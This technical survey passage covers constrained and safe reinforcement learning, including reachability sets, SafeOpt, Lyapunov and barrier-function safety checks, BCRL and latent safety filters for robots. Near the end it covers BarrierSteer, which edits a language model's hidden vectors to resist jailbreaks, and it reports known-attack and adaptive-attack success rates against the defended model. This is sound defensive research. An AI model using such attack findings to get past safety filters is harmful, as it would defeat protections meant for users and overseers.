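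An operator can combine the two methods by calibrating a starting value on sampled behaviour, as LARA does, then updating it from observed costs, as A-Lag does. Starting at 3.7 would prevent the city courier's 37 extra incidents, and the updates would begin correcting the rural trips after the first batch. Neither step prevents a single high-cost episode, so a limit on every episode still needs the outside counter and a fallback action. The counter should also record when the multiplier reaches its cap and stays there, because the operator then can't raise the penalty any further and the base policy is still over budget.

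## Safe sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions when the dynamics are known

A multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its cost limit, so it can't prevent a first crash. An operator who knows the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, can work out beforehand which actions would make a crash unavoidable and block them. The usual ways to certify that an action is safe are safe sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions.

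### Safe sets from reachability

Let $\ell(s)$ be a failure score that is positive if something has gone wrong in state $s$, and zero or negative otherwise. Reachability analysis extends this score to the future. In the form that Brahmanage and Kumar give, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

and the safe set contains every state with $V(s) \le 0$. The maximum finds the worst moment of an episode, and the minimum finds the policy that makes that moment least bad.

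Suppose a van must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and can brake at up to 4 m/s², so it needs at least $v^2/8$ metres to stop from speed $v$. Its failure score is 2 minus its distance from the wall in metres. At 12 metres and 8 m/s, full braking stops it 4 metres from the wall, so $V = -2$ and the state is safe. At the same distance and 10 m/s, it would need 12.5 metres to stop, so that state is outside the safe set.

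A check based on this set computes the state that a proposed action would lead to. If that state is outside the set, the check instead executes the policy that achieves the minimum, which here means full braking. The amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a table for distance and speed has 10,000 entries, but a table for six variables has a trillion.

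### Expanding a known safe set

Sometimes the operator can't compute the safe set but knows one setting that works, such as one choice of controller parameters. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, starts from that setting and expands outwards, searching over settings, so its safe set contains settings instead of states. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, describes SafeOpt's aim as no unsafe trials at all. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller and requires each trial to perform above a minimum level.

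After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error bar for every setting. In the version that *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) analyses, a new setting $x$ joins the safe set if some setting $z$ already in the set satisfies

$$l_n(z) - L\,\lVert z - x \rVert \ge 0.$$

Here $l_n(z)$ is the lower end of the error bar for the safety margin at $z$, and $L$ limits how fast the margin can change between settings.

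Suppose the operator wants to raise the van's speed cap. In trials at 3 m/s, the van always stops with at least 4 metres to spare. The stopping distance $v^2/8$ grows by at most 2 metres for each extra m/s at speeds up to 8 m/s, so $L = 2$ and caps up to 5 m/s are safe to try. If the van then stops with at least 2 metres to spare in trials at 5 m/s, caps up to 6 m/s are also safe to try.

SafeOpt chooses its next trial from the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. It tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that the set must grow after a limited number of trials unless no growth is possible at the chosen accuracy. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first expands the set, then looks for the best setting inside it.

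An operator could tune an external check in the same way, by starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it between trials. But the proof depends on $L$ and on the statistical model. If $L$ is too small, the algorithm may certify a setting that causes a crash. The algorithm also never finds a safe region that unsafe settings separate from its starting point.

### Lyapunov functions

Reachability suits failures that must never happen. For a budget on expected cost, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function. They start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already keeps within the budget, for example one that ignores reward and minimises cost. It is usually a different policy from the frozen base policy. A Lyapunov function $L(s)$ then has to satisfy three conditions:

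- $L$ is zero once the episode has ended;
- $L(s_0) \le b$ at the start, where $b$ is the budget;
- $L(s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[c(s,a) + L(s')]$ in every state, where $s'$ is the next state.

Any other policy that satisfies the last inequality in every state also stays within the budget. Rearranging the inequality shows that the expected cost of a step is at most the expected fall in $L$. Summing over the steps of an episode cancels the intermediate values of $L$, so the total expected cost is at most $L(s_0)$.

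#### Building the function

If $L$ were simply the baseline's expected future cost, it would leave no room for a more rewarding policy. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance $\epsilon$ to the cost of every step. The simplest version spreads the baseline's unused budget evenly:

$$\epsilon = \frac{b - J_c(\pi_B)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[T]},$$

where $J_c(\pi_B)$ is the baseline's expected total cost and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. With $Q_L(s,a) = c(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[L(s')]$, the requirement for a new policy $\pi$ becomes

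$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_B(a\mid s)\big)\, Q_L(s,a) \le \epsilon.$$

For the courier's day of ten trips with a budget of one incident, always taking the slow route is a suitable baseline. Its expected cost is zero, so $\epsilon = 1/10 = 0.1$. The fast route adds 0.3 to expected cost, so a policy that drives fast with probability $p$ needs $0.3p \le 0.1$, or $p \le 1/3$. The constrained optimum is $p = 1/3$, found here without a multiplier. The frozen imitator can't serve as the baseline because its expected cost of 1.8 a day is over budget.

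Chow and colleagues also give a more general version, a linear program that chooses a separate allowance for each state and maximizes their sum. Its solution puts the whole allowance on the state the baseline is least likely to visit, which may not be where the agent needs it. The courier makes each of the ten trips exactly once, so the program could put the entire allowance of 1 on a single trip. The courier would then drive fast only on that trip and earn 64 instead of 73.3.

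#### What Chow and colleagues found

In training, the algorithm improves the policy under this condition, makes the result the new baseline and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence stays within budget if the first one does. The policies also never get worse at the task, but they are guaranteed to include an optimal one only if the baseline is close enough to optimal, which is difficult to check without knowing the optimal policy.

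Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid where an agent must reach a goal while passing through few obstacles, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. With known dynamics, their policy-iteration algorithm stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most cases but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common. When the dynamics were unknown, they trained one network to predict the baseline's future cost and another to predict its remaining steps. Once the versions using these networks had found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe in the experiments, though the proof doesn't allow for errors in the networks.

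### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$, non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, applies to a state that changes continuously. A result from the 1940s, Nagumo's theorem, says that a system stays in the set if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. But a check that acts only at the boundary intervenes very late. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern condition, which applies throughout the set:

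$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The general form allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as $h$ does.

Ames and colleagues assume dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. The rate of change of $h$ is then $\dot h = A(x) + B(x)u$, where $A$ and $B$ follow from the dynamics and the gradient of $h$. Given a proposed action $u_0$, the check solves

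$$\min_u\ \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x) + B(x)u \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

This finds the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. With one constraint and no limits on the action, the answer is

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\big[-A - Bu_0 - \alpha h\big]_+}{\lVert B\rVert^2}\,B^\top.$$

If the proposed action already satisfies the inequality, the bracket is zero and the check leaves the action alone.

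#### The van and the wall

Suppose the policy sets the van's speed directly. The barrier function is the distance to the wall minus the required gap, $h = d - 2$. Driving towards the wall at speed $v$ makes $h$ fall at rate $v$, so $\dot h = -v$ and the inequality becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 2).$$

At 12 metres with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the largest permitted speed is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ m/s. If the policy proposes 8 m/s, the formula has $A = 0$ and $B = -1$, so the bracket is $8 - 5 = 3$ and the corrected speed is $8 - 3 = 5$ m/s. A proposed speed of 4 m/s would pass unchanged.

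If the van always drives at the limit, $h$ shrinks as $10e^{-0.5t}$. After two seconds the van is 5.7 metres from the wall and may drive at 1.8 m/s. It never reaches the 2-metre line. If a gust pushes it to 1.5 metres, the limit becomes −0.25 m/s, so the van has to reverse. Ames and colleagues prove that this recovery happens in general, which matters because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set.

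The proof assumes continuous control, but a sequence model issues one action at a time. If the van holds 5 m/s for one second, it reaches 7 metres and the next limit is 2.5 m/s. If it instead holds 5 m/s for three seconds because the model is slow to produce its next action, it hits the wall. In this example, an action may last at most $1/\alpha$, or two seconds.

#### Limited brakes

A real van can't change speed instantly, so suppose the policy controls acceleration instead, and the van is at 12 metres and moving at 8 m/s. The gap $d - 2$ is no longer a usable barrier function, because its rate of change depends on the current speed, which the action can't change immediately.

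Ames and colleagues solve this with a backup manoeuvre. For each state, they take $h$ to be the smallest gap that would occur if the system carried out the manoeuvre from there. With full braking as the manoeuvre,

$$h = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{8}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{vu}{4},$$

where $u$ is the acceleration. At 12 metres and 8 m/s, $h$ is 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the inequality is $-8 - 2u \ge -1$, so $u \le -3.5$. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the check changes the action from 0 to braking at 3.5 m/s². Full braking at 4 m/s² would also pass. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the backup manoeuvre satisfies the inequality everywhere in the resulting safe set, so the check always has a fallback action.

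The set depends on the manoeuvre, so a van that could also swerve might be safe in states that this function rejects. It also depends on the model being right. If ice reduces the maximum braking to 2 m/s², the van needs 16 metres to stop from 8 m/s, but the check still treats 12 metres as safe.

### Wrapping a sequence model

None of these calculations uses the policy's weights or hidden states. The guarantee holds however the policy chose its action, though a poor policy triggers more corrections.

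| Certificate | What it reads from the policy | What it needs from elsewhere | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable safe set | Proposed action | State, dynamics, a definition of failure and a policy that stays in the set | The system can avoid failure indefinitely |
| SafeOpt-style expansion | Nothing, beyond running the policy in trials | One safe setting, a measured margin and a limit on how fast it changes | With high probability, no trial is unsafe |
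| Lyapunov function | Action probabilities, or only actions with a stricter rule | State, a baseline within budget and its expected future cost | Expected cost stays within budget |
| Barrier function | Proposed action | State, dynamics and a safe action in every safe state | The state never leaves the set |

The Lyapunov check works better with access to the policy's action probabilities. Given the imitator's 60% probability of driving fast, the check can lower the share of fast trips to exactly one third. If it receives only proposed actions, it has to allow for a courier who always proposes driving fast. It can then execute each fast proposal with probability 1/3 and replace the others with the slow route. The imitator would drive fast on 20% of trips and earn 6.8 per trip instead of 7.33.

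For a decision transformer that steers a robot, the surrounding program would read the robot's position and speed from its sensors, correct each proposed action and add the executed action to the transformer's history. If the training log contains few such corrections, the transformer's later proposals may get worse, but the check will correct those too. The check fails when the sensors don't measure the danger. In SafeDarkRoom, for example, the agent can't see the obstacles, so the program couldn't compute the distance to the nearest one.

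### Agents that act through software and text

The same requirements are much harder to meet for an agent that runs commands and sends messages. A measurable state is usually the first one it fails. The van's check needs only two numbers, and sensors supply both. A software agent's state includes files on other machines, what other people are editing, which passwords still work and who has read an email, but the transcript records only what the agent's commands printed. Without the state, the operator can't evaluate $h$, however good the model of the dynamics is.

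In an isolated copy of a computer, the operator can get most of what the theory requires. The program can record the entire disk, run the proposed command in a second copy to see its effect, and restore the original if the result is bad. A simple barrier function is then $h$, the number of copies of a customer database minus one. Deleting a copy lowers $h$ by 1, so the check blocks any command that would make $h$ negative by deleting the last copy, and doing nothing is a safe fallback. But if another team can wipe a server that holds one of the copies, the count may be wrong when the command runs.

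Outside such a copy, the assumption that the dynamics are known also fails. The effect of an email depends on how its reader responds, and no simulator predicts that reliably. SafeOpt's assumption of smooth change fails as well, because similar text can have very different effects. The command `rm -r build/*` empties one folder. With an extra space, `rm -r build /*` deletes that folder and then everything else on the machine that the agent has permission to delete. With an $L$ large enough to cover this pair, SafeOpt could certify almost no new commands.

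A software agent often has a known safe starting state, since an agent that has done nothing has usually caused no harm. But stopping halfway can be unsafe, for example when the agent has moved half the records from one database to another. Restoring a file from a backup is easy, but nobody can take back a payment or a published password. An operator can therefore apply these certificates to the parts of the agent's work that have a recorded state and a tested way to return to a safe one, and has to use other checks for the rest.

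### Budget-conditioned reachability

When the dynamics are unknown but many logged episodes exist, Brahmanage and Kumar learn the safe set from data. Their method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability for reinforcement learning), defines safety by the remaining cost budget $\delta$ instead of by whether failure is avoidable. Let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting to minimize expected cost, and let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest such cost in state $s$. A state is safe for budget $\delta$ if $V_C^*(s) \le \delta$, and an action is permitted if $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$.

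This check allows more actions than one whose critic predicts the cost of continuing with the base policy. For the imitator's day of ten trips, such a critic predicted a cost of at least 1.62, and that check rejected both routes on the first trip. $Q_C^*$ is only 0.3 for the fast route, because the courier could take the slow route for the rest of the day. The base policy may never propose the careful actions that $Q_C^*$ assumes, so the check needs a fallback policy that takes them.

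#### Updating the budget

Subtracting each cost from the budget isn't enough in a random environment, because bad luck can leave the agent in a state where even the most careful policy needs more than the remaining budget. No action is then permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The new budget covers the lowest possible future cost from the state that occurred, plus whatever the last action left unused. Suppose the budget is 1.5 and an action has no immediate cost, but leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 2 or a state where it is 0. $Q_C^*$ is 1, so 0.5 of the budget is unused. With $\gamma = 1$, the new budget is 2.5 in the first state and 0.5 in the second, and the average is still 1.5.

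The average stays right in general because $Q_C^*(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')]$. Substituting this into the update gives

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta'] = \delta.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar apply this equation step by step to prove that a policy that takes only permitted actions always has another one available and keeps its expected total cost within the budget. The proof assumes exact values of $Q_C^*$ and $V_C^*$, and a budget at least as large as the expected cost of the most careful policy.

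Because the budget is defined in expectation, each fast trip lowers it by 0.3 whether or not an incident occurs. The budget starts at 1, so the check permits three fast trips and then blocks the rest. An incident on the first trip therefore doesn't stop the courier from driving fast on the second. The table shows three checks applied to the frozen imitator.

| Check over ten trips, budget 1 | Return | Mean cost | Days over budget |
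|---|---|---|---|
| Cost counter with slow fallback | 71.5 | 0.86 | 0% |
| Budget-conditioned check | 71.9 | 0.90 | 21% |
| Lyapunov condition | 73.3 | 1.00 | 26% |

The counter is better here, but an update that preserves the average becomes more useful when even the slow route has some risk.

#### Learning it from logs

BCRL has three steps:

1. Train a cost critic on the log, ignoring reward. The training rule weights errors so that the estimate moves towards the lowest cost among the logged actions.
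2. Add a budget to each logged step, drawn at random from values large enough to permit the logged action, and compute the next budget.
3. Train a policy to maximise reward on these extended steps, with the budget as an input.

Every example in the third step shows a permitted action, so the policy tends to choose permitted actions. At deployment, BCRL samples from this policy without comparing $Q_C^*$ with the budget. It also computes the budget input from the costs so far and the number of steps left, instead of using the update in the theorem. The proof therefore doesn't cover BCRL as deployed. An operator with a frozen policy could use the critic from the first step as an external check, which would be closer to the theorem than BCRL is.

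Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 simulated tasks, each with three budgets. The table gives average normalised return and, after the slash, average cost divided by the budget. CAPS trains several policies and switches between them as the budget runs down.

| Task group | BCRL | Constrained Decision Transformer | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym robots (21 tasks) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.36 / 0.76 |
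| Bullet robots (8 tasks) | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.57 / 0.86 |
| Simulated driving (9 tasks) | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.54 |

BCRL's average cost was below the budget in all 38 tasks, and in 16 of them it had the highest return of any method within budget. Individual results varied widely, however. In one button-pressing task, the cost ratio averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs must have gone well over budget.

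In a test based on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, BCRL learned to steer a vessel through crowded water, with a cost of 1 for each step within 555 metres of another ship. BCRL was that close in 26% of steps, compared with 30% for human captains, and reached its destination in 88% of episodes. CAPS was that close in only 23% of steps but reached its destination in only 73% of episodes. The other ships followed their recorded routes without reacting to the vessel being steered, so the test can't show whether its manoeuvres would have disrupted them.

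The guarantee depends on the critic, and the results change a great deal when its training changes. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped the critic's training early in six tasks, the effect was small or moderate in four. In the other two, where a simulated car drives in a circle, stopping at 20% of training raised the cost ratio from about 0.5 to 2.79 and 2.49, although they called the effect minor. A small change to one setting of the critic's training rule, from 0.2 to 0.3, raised the ratio in a ball-rolling task from 0.07 to 3.09. Brahmanage and Kumar could detect such failures by running the policy in a simulator. An operator who has only logs would have to compare the critic's predictions with held-out episodes, which may contain few examples of the careful behaviour that $Q_C^*$ assumes.

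## Barrier functions learned on hidden representations

An operator can compute a barrier function only from a measured state, such as the van's distance and speed. A robot arm with cameras has no sensor for how close an open bag is to spilling, and a language model has none for how close its text is to causing harm. Researchers replace the missing state with a hidden vector that a neural network computes from an image or text, and they train another network as the barrier function on that vector. The barrier inequality stays the same, but the barrier and usually the dynamics are now learned estimates.

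### Training a barrier from labelled images

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct version of this approach for robots. Its safety check uses its own encoder to turn camera images into a hidden vector $z$, and a world model to predict how $z$ changes after an action. The check doesn't use the policy's internals, so it can be added to a frozen policy.

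People label images as failed or not failed, because that is easier than rating how close each one is to failure. A margin function $\ell(z)$ learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. A critic then learns the reachability value from the previous section, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next hidden vector. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and it serves as the barrier. Write $Q_S(z,a)$ for the critic's estimate of the value after action $a$, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ for the choice of a separate policy trained to maximise it. Apart from a small allowance for error, an action passes if

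$$Q_S(z,a) \ge q\, Q_S(z, a_{\text{safe}}), \qquad 0 \le q < 1.$$

If the safest action has a value of 0.4 and $q$ is 0.85, any action with a value of at least 0.34 passes. The check samples up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds and, among those that pass, executes the one closest to the policy's proposed action. Earlier filters of this kind switched to the safety policy whenever the proposed action's value was too low.

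Nakamura and colleagues found two faults in the usual way of training the critic. One is that the critic learns from the safety policy's own behaviour, and the safest way to handle an open bag of sweets may be never to grasp it. The critic then sees almost no examples of lifting or dragging the bag, which it has to judge at deployment. The courier's critic had the same problem with fast trips in snow. The proposed fix is to take half the training data from the task policy. For that half, the training target uses the task policy's next action instead of the safest one. The critic therefore probably learns lower values than the definition gives, which makes it more cautious.

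The other fault is the shape of the margin function. A classifier's output jumps at the boundary and is nearly flat elsewhere, so almost all actions look equally safe until failure is close. Nakamura and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the slope of $\ell$ near a fixed value between safe and failed examples. They also prove that

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\},$$

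where $L_V$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are the fastest rates of change of the value, the margin and the dynamics, and $\gamma L_f$ must be below 1. They interpret this as showing that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. But an upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is enough.

In a simulated car task, the penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. The researchers then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

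| Check | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

When the system switched to the safety policy, the arm stalled in every trial where it would otherwise have spilled. With the smooth barrier, it finished most of the lifts. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, the arm spilled in 20% of trials when it used a barrier whose critic had no task data.

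Nakamura and colleagues say that a formal guarantee is impossible because their encoder, dynamics and critic are learned. The evidence for safety is therefore the 60 trials, which covered only three starting positions.

### Choosing the encoder

A hidden vector can support a barrier only if it contains the information that determines safety. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared existing encoders pretrained on large image or video collections. For each encoder, they trained one safety filter with the encoder frozen and one with it fine-tuned. The filters switched to a safety policy when a critic rated the proposed action unsafe.

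The table gives the mean number of failure states per episode over 50 simulated episodes. The first figure is for the frozen encoder and the second is for the fine-tuned one. DINOv2 appears twice because it can output either one summary vector per image or one vector per patch.

| Encoder | Humanoid placing an apple | Car on a plane | Car among hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary vector | 1.28 → 0.42 | 4.96 → 0.60 | 48.6 → 30.7 |
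| DINOv2, all patches | 3.52 → 4.62 | 9.80 → 2.58 | 57.7 → 35.8 |
| VC-1 | 4.76 → 1.74 | 8.92 → 7.26 | 53.5 → 19.4 |
| R3M | 1.88 → 0.44 | 8.44 → 7.90 | 73.4 → 48.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40 → 5.30 | 8.76 → 5.50 | 54.8 → 19.7 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.1 |

With frozen encoders, 6 of the 15 filters produced more failures than having no filter. Training a barrier on a frozen policy's existing activations could therefore make the policy less safe. Fine-tuning reduced failures in 14 of the 15 cases, but an operator would have to fine-tune a separate copy of the encoder, because changing the policy's own encoder would change the policy. Fine-tuning can also make the filter too cautious. Among the hazards, the car always reached its goal without a filter, but in only 26% of episodes with the fine-tuned summary vector.

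A good failure classifier didn't reliably lead to a good filter. In the humanoid task, the classifier on frozen DINOv2 patches had the highest correlation with the true failure labels, 0.77 against 0.45 for the summary vector, but the filter trained with it had nearly three times as many failures. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the patch representation, with about 75,000 numbers, is too large for a value function to learn from easily. An operator therefore has to test the whole filter in operation rather than rely on the classifier's accuracy alone.

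### One filter for several robot bodies

Training a new barrier for every robot takes a lot of resources, so Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. Their encoder produces one vector for each moving part of the arms, which includes the part's position and speed. The critic scores each part and combines the scores with a smooth version of the minimum, so the same network can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

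The experiment used five simulated robots and five tasks. A conventional planner controlled the arms but had no information about a box in their path, and the filter replaced any action whose predicted safety value was below zero. The researchers trained on four robots and tested on all five, then repeated this until each robot had been left out of training once.

| Measure | No filter | Filter, robots seen in training | Filter, robot left out |
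|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Average contact force | 179.6 N | 113.6 N | 102.9 N |

The filter still reduced collisions on four of the five robots when they were left out of its training. On the fifth, Piper, the collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The clearest success was a robot with seven joints per arm, whose collision rate fell from 66.0% to 60.4% although the filter had trained only on six-joint arms. However, the filter relies on a pre-trained encoder, whose training data may have included the left-out robots.

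Training on more robots seems to help, since filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the other four. The evidence is weak because the rate for robots left out of training varied by about 8 percentage points between training runs. Two versions with simpler encoders also came within 2 points of the full design on those robots.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that CrossSafe has no formal guarantee. The simulator computed the distance between robot and box from their approximate shapes, so careless human labels can't explain the remaining collisions. Even with a well-defined cost, a barrier function on hidden vectors can fail because of its encoder, critic or safety policy.

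### Steering a language model's hidden vectors

A language model computes a hidden vector for every token, so its text traces a path through the space of these vectors. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that keeps this path away from regions associated with harmful text. BarrierSteer changes the vector from which the model computes its token probabilities, whereas value-filtered decoding removes tokens. To use BarrierSteer, the operator must therefore be able to read and change hidden vectors while the model runs.

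To train the barriers, the researchers ran each language model on harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). A separate classifier labelled each full response safe or unsafe, and every hidden vector in the response received the same label, so even a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful. This produced about 2.75 million examples per model. The researchers then trained several small networks $h_k$ so that all of their outputs would be non-negative on safe vectors and at least one would be negative on each unsafe vector.

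#### The steering step

With one barrier $h$, each token goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the hidden vector $z_t$ at layer 20. If $h(z_t) \ge 0$, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, take the change since the previous token, $d = z_t - z_{t-1}$, as the proposed action.
3. Find the change $u$ closest to $d$ that satisfies $\nabla h(z_t)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h(z_t)$.
4. Replace $z_t$ with $z_{t-1} + u$ and let the model continue from there.

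Step 3 has the same closed-form solution as the correction to the van's speed, with $d$ as the proposed action and $\nabla h$ in place of $B$.

Suppose the barrier is linear and its value fell from 1 at the previous token to −0.5 at this one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the inequality requires a rise of at least 0.05, so the check replaces the fall of 1.5 with a rise of 0.05, and the new value is 1.05. If the value was already −0.5 at the previous token, the same rise brings it to −0.45, which is still outside the safe set.

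Tran and colleagues prove that such an edit keeps a vector inside the learned safe set, or shrinks the violation if it is outside. The proof assumes that the hidden vector moves exactly as $u$ specifies. In a real model, the next vector depends on which token the model samples and what its layers compute from it, so the theorem doesn't show that a whole response stays in the set. BarrierSteer instead rechecks the barrier at every token. Tran and colleagues also state that the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing harm correctly, and that it applies to hidden vectors and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

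#### Merging several barriers

An operator may want separate barriers for privacy, violence and fraud. Solving for all of them at once is slow, so BarrierSteer merges them into one:

$$H(z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa h_k(z)}.$$

$H$ is never higher than the lowest $h_k$, so $H \ge 0$ implies that every barrier is satisfied. A smaller constant $\kappa$ makes the merged barrier stricter. If two barriers both equal 0.5, $H$ is 0.49 at $\kappa = 100$ but −0.19 at $\kappa = 1$, even though both are satisfied.

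Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and tested them on 1,120 new prompts. The unmodified model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the prompts. A single barrier lowered this to 4.7% on average across all categories, and the merged barrier lowered it to 0.9%.

The theorem probably doesn't explain that last result. The experiment used $\kappa = 0.01$, at which $H$ can be non-negative only if the 14 barriers average at least $\ln 14 / 0.01 = 264$. Training only requires them to be non-negative on safe text, so the merged safe set may well be empty. Whenever any barrier is negative, the inequality then requires a very large increase in $H$, and the check changes the hidden vector by a large amount. At $\kappa = 50$, where $H$ is close to the lowest barrier, the harmful rate was 7.6%.

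The results for this experiment include only the harmful rate, not the effect on harmless requests. The experiment used a strength of $\alpha = 1$. In a different test at that strength, the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

#### Results under attack

The main experiment used milder steering and 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. The table compares the unmodified model with BarrierSteer. The first column is an average over nine kinds of attack that also appeared in training. An adaptive attack searches for prompts that defeat the defended model.

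| Model | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

Steering slowed generation only slightly, from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds for a set of responses with Qwen. The direction of the correction also matters. When the barrier on Gemma only triggered a fixed change to the hidden vector, known attacks still succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the change.

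On Gemma, the defence stopped every known attack tested, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded more than half the time. The outcome also depends on the steering strength. Tran and colleagues state that these results use $\alpha = 0.01$, but for every model except Qwen they match the results listed elsewhere for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73% of the time, no less often than with no defence. Raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 on Qwen doubled refusals of harmless prompts to 60%, so no single strength suits all models. Even at 0.01, Qwen's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although several other steering methods caused a similar drop.

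### A clearance margin for generated text

An ordinary barrier allows the system to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can carry it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, propose a barrier that also enforces a minimum distance. They set $h$ to a toxicity limit minus the toxicity score of the last token's vector, and require $h$ to stay above a clearance margin $\varepsilon$. For this they use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as $h$ approaches the margin:

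$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}, \qquad \dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big).$$

Here $h_c$ is a target clearance above $\varepsilon$, and $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. The simulation uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$. With these values, the inequality requires $h$ to rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when the clearance is 0.2, and allows it to fall at up to 0.28 when the clearance is 0.4. The clearance therefore never drops below its starting value or $h_c$, whichever is lower.

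The proof treats the transformer as a system that changes continuously from layer to layer. The controller adjusts the first token's vector, which affects the last token through the attention mechanism. Like the van's brakes, this adjustment changes how fast $h$ is moving but can't change $h$ immediately. The proof requires several conditions:

- The toxicity score must be smooth. If a smooth substitute differs from the real classifier by up to $\eta$, the margin shrinks to $\varepsilon - \eta$.
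- Adjusting the first token must be able to move the last one in any direction, and the toxicity score must always have a non-zero slope. Someone has to verify both for the particular model and region.
- The text must start with a clearance above $\varepsilon$. If it starts below $h_c$, its clearance must already be rising fast enough.
- The controller must act continuously, with no limit on the size of its adjustments.

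The guarantee ends if the system leaves the verified region. Singh and colleagues tested the new method on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and toxicity depends on its angle from a chosen safe direction. In 150 trials, the median closest distance to the limit was 0.340 with the new method and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. Neither method crossed the limit, but the new method broke its own margin in 1.3% of trials. Singh and colleagues suspect the simulation's finite time steps caused this, because the proof assumes continuous control, but they haven't confirmed it.

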